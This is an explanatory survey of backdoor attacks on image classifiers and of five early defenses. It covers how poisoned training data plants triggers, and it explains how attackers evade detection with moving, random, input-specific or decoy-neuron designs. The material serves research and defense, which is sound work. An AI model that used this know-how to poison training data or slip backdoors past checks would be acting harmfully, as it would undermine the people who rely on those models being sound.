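# Backdoor defenses: from fixed patch triggers to functional and dynamic triggers

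## What is a backdoor trigger, and what forms can it take?

A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a neural network, usually by tampering with its training. The network works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but it returns the answer the attacker wants when an input carries the trigger, a change the attacker chose in advance. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, dates the first attacks to 2017 and the first countermeasures to 2018.

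To train a classifier, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until the label that the network returns for each training picture matches the one supplied with it. This procedure does not distinguish useful patterns from planted ones. If an attacker ensures that every training picture with a yellow square is labeled "speed limit", the network learns to rely on the square to predict that label. Security researchers call this poisoning the training data. Attackers have opportunities to do this because training is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it, download a finished model, or collect pictures from sources they cannot check.

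In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the attack on a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs. They assumed that a user outsources the training, tests the returned network on pictures the trainer has never seen, and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The backdoor therefore had to preserve accuracy on normal pictures. The dataset held 8,612 images in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Gu and colleagues added copies of stop signs with a small image, about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of the sign, and labeled these copies as speed-limit signs. They trained one network with a yellow square as the small image, one with a bomb and one with a flower.

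With the yellow square, the network misclassified 90.3% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The rate was 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. On normal pictures, the yellow-square network had an average accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labeled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

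The average accuracy hides a larger drop in one class. In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on normal speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, while the average over all classes only fell to 87.1%. A user who compared each class's accuracy with that of a clean network might have become suspicious, but one who only checked that the average met a set threshold would probably have noticed nothing.

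Gu and colleagues also examined a traffic-sign network with a yellow-square backdoor. In one of its late layers, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The values a network computes in its inner layers before it outputs a label are called latent features, and several later defenses search them for such traces. The trace can also survive retraining. When the researchers retrained a backdoored network for US signs on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user of a downloaded model might, it correctly classified 74.9% of normal Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a clean network retrained the same way, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

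### How researchers measure a backdoor

The target label is the class that the backdoored model outputs when it sees the trigger, "speed limit" in the example above. Most experiments use one target label for all inputs, but the target can also depend on the input's true class. In a test with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues backdoored a model to label each triggered digit as the next one up, and it did so for more than 99% of them.

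Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target label. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender repairing a model wants to lower the ASR without reducing clean accuracy.

Papers differ on whether the ASR should include pictures that already belong to the target class. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, include them, mention that some other papers don't, and consider the difference small. It is small when the ASR is close to 100%, but it matters more when the ASR is low. For example, if a defense completely removes a backdoor from a ten-class model that makes no mistakes, and the test set is evenly divided, one picture in ten already belongs to the target class. The ASR is then 10% with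 those pictures included and 0% without them. Residual success rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

### The trigger as a function

It is convenient to write a trigger as an operation T that takes a clean input x and returns the triggered input T(x), much as Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, do. The oldest form, the patch trigger, then has a simple formula:

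T(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the picture as a grid of pixel values, p is a pattern of the same size, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The picture is unchanged where m is 0, replaced by the pattern where m is 1, and mixed with it in between. Nguyen and Tran (2020) describe BadNets this way in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* and add that the mask must be small for the trigger to be inconspicuous. For a white three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of a 32-by-32 picture, p is white, and m is 1 on the square's nine pixels and 0 on the other 1,015.

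In the early literature, a patch trigger has the same m and p for every x, and the designers of the first defenses assumed this. This constancy also weakens the attack. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), which calls such triggers "static", showed that the attack is vulnerable when the trigger in a test image doesn't match the one used in training. Real patches vary a little more than the formula allows, however. Gu and colleagues scaled their sticker to the size of the sign in each photograph, so the mask covered different pixels even though the sticker kept its place on the sign.

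**Dynamic triggers.** In a dynamic trigger, m, p or both vary from one input to the next. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) proposed the idea in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. In the simplest of their three versions, the attacker places a random pattern on each picture at a spot chosen at random from a permitted list. Any such pattern at any permitted spot on any picture leads to the target label. For example, one portrait might have a blue sticker on the cheek and another a striped sticker on the hat. The patch formula still describes each picture, but no single pair of m and p describes them all.

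**Input-specific triggers.** Here the picture itself determines the trigger, so that m and p become functions of x:

T(x) = (1 − m(x)) · x + m(x) · p(x)

Nguyen and Tran use a dynamic trigger, in which a second neural network computes the pattern for each picture. They also require that different pictures receive clearly different triggers and that a trigger made for one picture has no effect on another. For example, a photograph of a dog and one of a truck might each have their own faint squiggle. Each squiggle activates the backdoor on its own photograph, but if someone copies the dog's squiggle onto the truck, the model still classifies the photograph as a truck.

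Nguyen and Tran tested this by swapping triggers between pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their model assigned 99.32% of pictures to the target label when each carried its own trigger. Borrowed triggers only lowered the model's accuracy from 94.65% on clean pictures to 88.16%. A defender who finds one of Salem and colleagues' random patches can confirm that it works by trying it on other pictures, but an input-specific trigger is of little use beyond the picture it came from.

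A **functional trigger** is a transformation of the whole input. For example, the sepia filter in a phone's photo app recomputes the color of every pixel by one rule and adds no object to the scene. A slight warp moves each part of the picture a tiny distance, as if the photograph were printed on a rubber sheet and stretched a little. In both cases T(x) is F(x), where F is the filter or the warp. The patch formula can represent this if m is 1 everywhere and p is the finished picture F(x), but this isn't very useful, because p would differ for every photograph and the formula would not include F, the rule that stays constant.

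Blended triggers are a borderline case between patch and functional triggers. The attacker lays a faint image over the entire photograph, such as a cartoon at one tenth of full strength. The patch formula still holds, with m equal to 0.1 on every pixel and p always the same cartoon. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats blending as a separate category from patches and dynamic triggers. Here it makes more sense to count it as functional, since the change reaches every part of the input, even though the pattern is fixed.

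A trigger can be both functional and dynamic, such as a color filter whose tint depends on the photograph. A trigger can also be semantic, which means it is a feature with its own meaning in the scene, such as a person's sunglasses or smile.

### The same words for different things

The original papers use these words in other senses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, says that functional triggers "are embedded throughout the image or change according to the input". *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, also calls a trigger functional if it is spread through the image or depends on the input. Both definitions cover a sepia filter and a squiggle that changes with each picture, although the two cause different problems for a defender. The NIST glossary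 defines a "functional attack" differently, as an attack optimized for a set of data rather than for each data point.

Definitions of "dynamic" vary. Abad and colleagues reserve the term for triggers that are unique to each sample, which seems to make random patches hard to classify, because the same patch can be used on many pictures. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses it more broadly, for triggers whose appearance or location varies across samples. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) uses the warp that Nguyen and Tran introduced in *WaNet* (2021) as its representative example of a dynamic attack.

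A warping trigger can apply the same distortion to every image, though it could arguably be called dynamic because which pixels change, and by how much, depends on the image. To check that their method was stable, Nguyen and Tran trained eight models, each with its own random warping field (a map of how far each point in the image moves), and the attack worked about equally well in all eight. A defender who recovered a model's warping field could apply it to any image, which is impossible with an input-specific trigger.

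From here on, a "functional" trigger is a transformation of the whole input, and a "dynamic" trigger is one whose location or pattern varies between inputs. A warp that uses the same warping field for every input is functional but not dynamic. The table compares this usage with the two taxonomies.

| Change to the picture | Vassilev and colleagues | Cinà and colleagues | Term used from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
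| A patch whose place varies | dynamic | patch | dynamic |
| A pattern computed from the picture | functional | functional | dynamic and input-specific |
| One fixed warp | functional | functional | functional |

Researchers agree more on the forms a trigger can take than on what to call them. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (August 2026) lists visible patches, blends, filters, warps, semantic features, physical objects and imperceptible perturbations. Most researchers would have found this list familiar in 2021.

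### What a defender can see

How much a trigger's form matters to a defender depends on whether the defender has the training data, has only the finished model, or can watch inputs as they arrive at run time.

A defender who holds the training data can examine every picture together with its label, or train a network on the data and compare the latent features of pictures that share a label. This defender has a great advantage because the triggered pictures are somewhere in the data. In the traffic-sign example, a person who looked through the speed-limit class would find stop signs with yellow squares on them. Some attackers avoid leaving such mislabeled pictures by using a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned picture keeps its correct label. A defender with the data often controls the training as well, and can drop suspicious pictures or change the procedure to reduce their influence.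 These defenses don't help the customer of a dishonest trainer, which is why Nguyen and Tran set them aside.

A defender who has only the finished model has its weights and can run the network on any picture, read its latent features, and calculate how the output would respond to a change in each pixel. The defender usually also has a small set of clean pictures, which Abad and colleagues describe as a standard assumption, but no example of the trigger. To search for it, the defender must start with some idea of its form, so the range of possible forms is a much bigger problem than it is for someone with the training data. Popovic and colleagues, for instance, assume that the defender knows a few general templates, including patches, blends, filters and warps, but not the details of the particular attack.

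If the supplier offers the model only as an online service, the defender can send it pictures and read its answers but cannot inspect its weights. The defender therefore cannot use defenses that require access to the network's internals.

At run time, the defender sees each input as it arrives and the model's response to it. Triggered pictures appear among the ordinary ones, and the defender can reject a suspicious picture or try to clean it before the model uses it. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger in advance if triggered inputs behave measurably differently from normal ones. However, the check has to be quick, and a false alarm means rejecting a legitimate input. Popovic and colleagues raise the more basic objection that developers of systems such as self-driving cars have to know whether the model is sound before anyone depends on it, and cannot wait for the first attack on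 a user to find out.

Most published defenses work on models that are already trained. Abad and colleagues place nearly 60% of the defenses in their review after training. This group must include run-time checks, because the review's scheme has no later stage. Another 33% intervene during training, and defenses that only clean the data beforehand are rare. Abad and colleagues consider this imbalance a mistake, because a defender who acts after training has to assume that the attack has already succeeded.

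## How did the first defenses find a fixed patch?

Much of the later work builds on five defenses from 2018 and 2019. Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning work on a trained model, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures search the training data, and STRIP checks inputs at run time. They usually did well in their original tests, which mainly used small fixed patterns like the BadNets sticker. These methods are no longer state of the art, but they show what a defender can do when the trigger is always the same.

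### Searching for the smallest change that works

A patch backdoor makes a classifier give a picture the target label when only a few pixels are changed. Getting an ordinary classifier to label every traffic sign "speed limit" would require repainting much of each picture. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to test for a backdoor, and needs only the model and a set of correctly labeled clean pictures.

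The test uses the patch formula, but the mask m and the pattern p are now unknown. The defender picks a label t, supposes that it is the target, and searches for the m and p that minimize

Σ ℓ(t, f((1 − m) · x + m · p)) + λ · |m|

The sum runs over the clean pictures x, and f is the model's prediction. The loss ℓ is high when the model gives t a low probability, so the first term favors a pattern that sends every picture to t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the values in the mask, roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers. The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a large mask. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern sent more than 99% of the clean pictures to t.

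The search uses gradient descent. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each mask value and each color would affect the total, makes the changes that lower it, and repeats. The mask values m can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because small changes would be impossible if each pixel of the mask could only be on or off.

The defender repeats the search for every label and ends up with one mask per label. If the model has a backdoor, the mask for the target label should be much smaller than the others. To decide what counts as much smaller, Wang and colleagues calculate an anomaly index for each label:

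anomaly index = |mask size − median mask size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances between each mask size and the median size. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation, so the index is roughly the number of standard deviations between a mask's size and the median. The test flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large masks because they only mean that a label is hard to reach.

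As an invented example, suppose the search returns masks of sizes 12, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73 and 75 for ten labels. The median is 67. The distances from the median are 55, 7, 5, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and their median is 4.5. The label with a mask of 12 scores 55 / (1.4826 × 4.5), or about 8.2, so the test flags it. The label with the next smallest mask, 60, scores only about 1.0. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the mask of 12 would score only about 2.9, because this single extreme value lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

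Wang and colleagues backdoored four models, using a white square that covered about 1% of the picture as the trigger. One model recognized handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset, with ten labels), one recognized German traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 labels), and two recognized faces (PubFig, 65 labels, and YouTube Face, 1,283 labels). They also tested two face models that other researchers had backdoored with triggers covering 7% of the picture. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2.

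The method was less precise about which label was the target. It flagged 23 harmless labels along with the real one in the YouTube Face model, and one harmless label in one of the two borrowed models. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because the harmless labels were easier to reach than the rest, and repairing them as well reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Their view is reasonable if the defender intends to repair the model anyway. Six backdoored models are too few to estimate well how often the test would miss a backdoor or wrongly flag a clean model.

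The comparison also requires most labels to be clean, because the median has to represent a normal label. When Wang and colleagues planted a separate backdoor for each of several labels in the traffic-sign model, detection became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had one. The search still recovered the triggers, so a person looking at the masks could have recognized them.

The recovered pattern is not always the attacker's, because the search is for the smallest pattern that works. In the traffic-sign model, the two were close. The original square covered 16 pixels, and the recovered mask had a size of 14.7 and was in the same corner. In one of the borrowed face models, the original trigger had a size of 3,481, but the recovered one had a size of only 311 and was in a different part of the picture. The attackers had designed the original trigger to excite particular neurons,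 and a much smaller pattern also excited them.

This can matter for repair, though not for detection. Wang and colleagues tried to repair the same face model by removing the neurons that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger. After they removed 30% of the neurons in one layer, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of pictures, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3%.

Retraining gave better results. Wang and colleagues took a sample of the training data, usually a tenth, and added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those pictures while keeping the correct labels. They then trained the model on the sample once. In the traffic-sign model, the ASR fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. The ASR fell to 6.7% or less in all six models. As a control, they retrained the models on clean pictures alone. The ASR stayed above 93% in all four models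 with a white square, so repairing those four required the recovered trigger.

The main practical drawback is the time the search takes. For YouTube Face, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for all the labels, on one graphics card. They reduced this to 1.3 hours by running every search partway, then finishing only the most suspicious ones and a random selection for comparison.

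### Laying other pictures over the input

A run-time check only has to decide whether the current input contains a trigger, so it doesn't need this kind of search. To do this, *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the input with other pictures and checks whether the model still gives a confident answer.

In one example, a digit classifier had a backdoor that made it label any digit with a small white square as a 7. When a clean 8 was blended in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, like one transparent slide laid over another, the model's labels varied. When the 8 had the white square, the model labeled all four blends as a 7. The other digits obscured the 8 but left the square visible, and the model relied on the square.

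The full procedure takes N clean pictures at random, blends each with the input, and runs all the blends through the model. For each blend the model outputs a probability for every class. STRIP measures how spread out these probabilities are with Shannon entropy and takes the average:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability the model assigns to class i for blend n. The entropy of one prediction is 0 if a single class gets all the probability, and about 3.3 bits if ten classes get equal probability. A low average across the blends suggests that the input contains a trigger.

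The formula averages the uncertainty of each prediction and doesn't compare the predictions with one another, although Gao and colleagues describe this as a test of whether they agree. If a model labeled the four blends 5, 3, 0 and 7 with complete certainty, the average uncertainty would be 0, just as for a triggered picture. The test works because a model's prediction for a blend of two ordinary pictures is usually uncertain.

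The defender has no triggered inputs, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues calculate H for a set of clean pictures, assume the values are normally distributed, and choose what share of clean inputs they are willing to reject. If they accept 1%, the threshold is the value that 1% of clean inputs fall below.

Each STRIP experiment used 100 blends per input and included 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures. On CIFAR-10, STRIP caught every triggered picture with a small or large pattern, even when the threshold rejected only 0.5% of clean pictures. It also caught every triggered picture on GTSRB.

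The weakest result was for the white square on handwritten digits. Gao and colleagues write that rejecting 1% of clean inputs always kept the share of missed triggers below 1%, but their table gives 1.85% for this case. To get below 1%, they had to reject 3% of clean digits. This is probably because the model is fairly confident even about blended digits. Their average entropy was 0.196, compared with 0.97 for CIFAR-10 pictures in the model with the small trigger, so the entropy of triggered digits can't be much lower than that of clean ones.

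STRIP takes little compute. For the traffic-sign model, ten blends were enough, and the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that a normal prediction took. STRIP also needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights, so a customer of an online service could use it if the service returns those probabilities.

Gao and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the test. They trained a model to give random-looking answers when a triggered picture was blended with another one. The backdoor still worked on 99.95% of triggered pictures, and their entropies overlapped with those of clean pictures. But the entropy of clean pictures also rose above 3.0, close to the maximum, and no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender would probably notice this while setting the threshold. The experiment doesn't show whether a more careful attacker could avoid this side effect.

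### Separating the poisoned training samples

Latent features are more useful than pixels for finding poisoned training pictures. Comparing pixels works poorly because a small patch changes very little and the pictures in a class already differ a lot.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, explain that a backdoored network can give two images the same label for different reasons, and that this difference should appear in its inner layers. The network labels a normal speed-limit sign correctly because it recognizes the features of a speed-limit sign. It gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because it recognizes the sticker, along with the features of a stop sign. The network also has to keep telling ordinary stop signs and speed-limit signs apart, so it can't treat all their features alike.

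In Activation Clustering, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data. The defender then runs every training sample through it, records the values in the last hidden layer, and sorts the samples by label. For each label, the defender compresses the values to about ten numbers per sample, because distances between points become less informative when each point has thousands of coordinates. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides that label's samples into two groups.

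K-means always returns two groups, even if a class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to do this:

- **Size.** Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, with 70/30 as the most uneven case, while a class with 15% poison typically split 85/15. This is quick, but the defender needs to know roughly how much poison to expect.
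- **Fit.** A statistic called the silhouette score measures how well two groups describe the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but the ranges overlapped.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect group and then asks it to label that group. This was the most reliable method, although it requires a second round of training.

Chen and colleagues tested reclassification on a model whose backdoor made it label 9s with a trigger as 0s. When they removed the suspect group from the 0 class and retrained the model, it labeled 90% of the group as 9s and only 1% as 0s. The removed samples were evidently 9s with a trigger. The defender also learns the correct labels this way, which helps in repairing the model.

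On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, Activation Clustering assigned 99.97% of samples to the correct group, while clustering the raw pixels in the same way got only 58.6% right. On US traffic signs with a sticker as the trigger, it made no mistakes. It also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class, where k-means could have separated the digits from one another instead of separating clean samples from poisoned ones. But in all these experiments, poisoned samples made up about a tenth of the class or more. The traffic sign experiments needed more than 10% because the model didn't learn the backdoor at 10% or less.

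Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rely on the same separation but don't divide the samples into groups. They give each sample an outlier score instead. For each label, the defender collects the latent features R(x) of all the samples and subtracts their average R̄. The next step is to find the direction v in which the resulting points are most spread out, known as the top singular vector. The score of a sample is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

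score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker could have poisoned, so the defender needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples.

The direction v is likely to point toward the poisoned samples because a separate second group of points increases the variance along the line between the two groups. Suppose a fraction ε of the samples with one label is poisoned, and Δ is the difference between the average features of the clean and poisoned samples. The poisoned group then adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. If this is large compared with the normal variation within each group, v will be close to the direction of Δ.

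Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. With 5% poison, this means that the two averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. With 1%, they must be about 24 apart. The method can also work with smaller gaps, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, it explains why a small number of poisoned samples is harder to find than a large one.

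Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabeled pictures to one class, each marked with a colored pixel, an X or an L in a fixed place. In most runs, the method left fewer than ten poisoned pictures in the training set. After retraining, the ASR was within about one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake. In the weakest case, apparently a single gray pixel on pictures of airplanes, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures remained. These were too few to preserve the backdoor, and the ASR fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

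Spectral Signatures also removes clean data, because the defender doesn't know which label is the target and the algorithm therefore removes samples from every class. With an upper limit of 250 poisoned pictures, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. This didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it might in a class with only a few hundred pictures. Researchers still study Spectral Signatures outside image classification. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, examines it as a defense for models that process program code.

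### Removing idle neurons

The BadNets experiments had shown that some neurons in a backdoored network activate only when the trigger is present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried to remove the backdoor by pruning these neurons. Their method doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor, so the defender applies it to any model from an untrusted source.

The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, which combines the simpler features that earlier layers detect. The defender then removes these neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. Liu and colleagues observed three phases. At first nothing changes, because neither clean nor triggered inputs use the removed neurons. Then the ASR falls sharply while clean accuracy stays about the same. Finally, clean accuracy begins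 to fall as well. The defender can't measure the ASR without the trigger, so must use clean accuracy to decide when to stop. Liu and colleagues stopped when it had dropped by 4 percentage points.

The second step is fine-tuning, which means briefly training the pruned network on clean data. This restores most or all of the lost accuracy and takes minutes or hours, while training from scratch can take days.

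Liu and colleagues tested the method on a face-recognition model triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit model triggered by a fixed noise pattern, and a traffic-sign model triggered by a Post-it note. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each treatment.

| Model | No defense | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
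| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

The combination worked at least as well as either step alone in all three models, and it reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The remaining 29% attack success rate for traffic signs overstates the backdoor's effect, because that backdoor had no target label and any wrong answer on a sign with a Post-it note counted as a success.

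Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of fine-tuning to gradient descent, which only adjusts the weights of neurons that at least one training input activates. If clean inputs never activate the backdoor neurons, training on clean inputs leaves those neurons unchanged. This explanation fits the results for traffic signs but not for faces, where fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely. Wang and colleagues had less success with Fine-Pruning on German traffic signs, where it quickly reduced the model's accuracy.

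### The assumptions behind the five defenses

Each defense depends on at least one property that small fixed patches usually have:

| Assumption | Defenses that need it |
|---|---|
| One pattern works on all inputs | Neural Cleanse, STRIP |
| The pattern is small | Neural Cleanse |
| The pattern still works when another picture is laid over it | STRIP |
| Poisoned samples separate from clean ones in latent features | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures |
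| The backdoor is in neurons that clean inputs leave idle | Fine-Pruning, in its pruning step |

Some of these assumptions can fail even for a fixed patch, for instance if an attacker makes a patch that only works on certain classes. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 model that classified triggered pictures from seven classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but the trigger worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Triggered and clean pictures still had visibly different entropies on average, but a defender who has never seen a triggered picture doesn't know what difference to look for. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is not effective against such class-specific triggers.

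For Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues suggest running a separate search for each pair of source and target labels. They tried this successfully with one pair of handwritten digits. A model with 43 labels would need 1,806 searches instead of 43, although they believe a smarter search order could avoid most of the extra work.

Neural Cleanse can miss a large trigger because it compares the sizes of masks. In the invented example above, a backdoor with a mask of 55 instead of 12 would score only 1.8, and the test would miss it. Wang and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square in the traffic-sign model and found that detection failed once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. They attribute the difference to the number of labels, because a model that distinguishes more classes needs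 larger changes to send every picture to one of them. Its normal masks are therefore larger, and the mask for a big trigger is still unusually small by comparison.

STRIP has no such limit. Gao and colleagues laid a cartoon of Hello Kitty over the entire picture at 30% strength, and the test still separated all the clean pictures from the triggered ones. This blended trigger counts as functional here, so a functional trigger that covers the whole picture doesn't necessarily defeat STRIP. The margin was small, however, with a lowest entropy of 0.0035 among clean pictures and a highest of 0.0024 among triggered ones. STRIP needs a trigger that remains effective when the picture is blended with others, and an opaque or fairly strong fixed pattern usually does. Even when they reduced a small patch to 10% strength, the test missed only 0.1% of triggered pictures.

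The assumption that poisoned samples separate from clean ones in latent features is easiest to justify when the poisoned samples are mislabeled and visibly contain the trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned samples are correctly labeled and show no visible trigger. The researchers tested Spectral Signatures against it with the advantage that the poisoned class was already known. That class had 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and the defense was allowed to remove 135. For most pairs of classes it removed none of the poisoned pictures, and in the best case it removed almost half. A plot of the latent features showed hardly any separation between poisoned and clean pictures. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that separation can also be poor when the trigger is very subtle, such as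 a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues removed most single-pixel poison from the same dataset, so the result probably depends on how the defender measures separation as well as on the trigger.

Liu and colleagues tested the last assumption. They trained backdoored models in which clean and triggered inputs used the same neurons, and the idle neurons were only decoys. Pruning removed the decoys and left the backdoor intact. In the face model, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the ASR began to drop. Fine-tuning was more effective here than against the ordinary traffic-sign backdoor, because clean inputs activated the neurons that contained the backdoor, so training could change them. The full Fine-Pruning procedure reduced the ASR to 0% for faces and spoken digits and to 37% for traffic signs.

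## Why did triggers that change from input to input defeat them?

Neural Cleanse and STRIP work best when one pattern activates the backdoor on every input. A fixed trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because a model trained with the trigger in only one place may not respond to it elsewhere.

Li and colleagues tested how changing a static trigger's position or shade at test time affects the attack success rate (ASR). They trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with a black-and-gray 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The ASR was 100% when the square was in the same place at test time, but it fell below 50% when they moved the square by two or three pixels. When they left the square in place and changed the shade of its gray pixels, darker shades reduced the ASR sharply, while lighter ones had no effect.

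This suggests a defense: change every picture slightly before it reaches the model. Li and colleagues tested two ways to do this. Flip mirrors the picture from left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture by a few pixels, then restores its original size by adding black padding at random around it. Neither method requires clean pictures or access to the model's weights, and both take almost no time. Neural Cleanse took about 22 hours on the same ResNet-34 models.

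The table shows the attack success rate on ResNet-34. The faint square has 20% strength, and the clean-label attack uses a different, symmetrical trigger. In the last three rows, the attacker varied the trigger during training.

| Attack | No defense | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Faint square | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
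| Clean-label | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |
| Square, varied | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint square, varied | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Clean-label, varied | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.7% |

Flip failed against the clean-label attack because mirroring the picture leaves a symmetrical trigger unchanged. The four-pixel ShrinkPad worked against all three static triggers, although it reduced clean accuracy from 94.1% to 91.4% in the model with the square trigger. Changes that left the trigger in place did little to stop the attacks. When Li and colleagues added enough random noise to reduce clean accuracy to 36.4%, the ASR for the square was still 100%.

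The defense stops working if the attacker randomly flips and shrinks the poisoned pictures before training. The square then appears in many places and at slightly different sizes, always with the target label, so the network learns to respond to it wherever it is. Li and colleagues checked this by tracing which parts of the network mattered most for its predictions on 100 pictures. For a triggered picture that had gone through ShrinkPad, the ordinary backdoored model used much the same parts as for a clean picture, whereas the model trained on varied triggers used the same parts as for an untransformed triggered picture.

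This robustness only holds for changes about as large as those in training. When the defender shrank the pictures by more than the attacker's maximum of four pixels, the attack success rate fell steeply again. But the defender doesn't know that maximum, and shrinking the pictures more lowers accuracy further.

Varying the trigger also makes the attack more practical in the physical world, where a camera's distance and angle change how the trigger looks. Li and colleagues printed some triggered pictures and photographed them from near and far. The model trained on varied triggers labeled all the photographs shown in the paper as "deer", its target label, while the ordinary backdoored model labeled them correctly.

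### Patches with random patterns and places

In these experiments the patch moved but stayed recognizably the same. Salem and colleagues varied the pattern as well. Their simplest attack, Random Backdoor, samples each patch at random. The second, the Backdoor Generating Network (BaN), uses a neural network to turn random numbers into patches that suit the backdoored model. The third, conditional BaN (c-BaN), also gives this network the target label, so it can produce different patches for different labels.

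The third version, c-BaN, matters when a model has several target labels. In the first two versions, the position of the patch determines the label. For example, any patch near the left edge might lead to "plane" and any one near the right edge to "ship". In c-BaN, the pattern determines the label, so patches for different labels can appear in the same place.

Salem and colleagues tested the attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, which they divided into eight classes by makeup, smile and whether the mouth was open. The attack success rate was at or near 100% on all three. With every label as a target, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92% to 92.1%, compared with 92.4% for a clean model.

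The triggers varied less than the word "random" suggests. Most of the experiments allowed only four positions. The c-BaN attack still worked with 16 positions, but when Salem and colleagues let the patch appear anywhere in the picture, clean accuracy and the ASR dropped significantly. On handwritten digits, BaN's patches also looked very similar to one another until the researchers added more randomness to the network.

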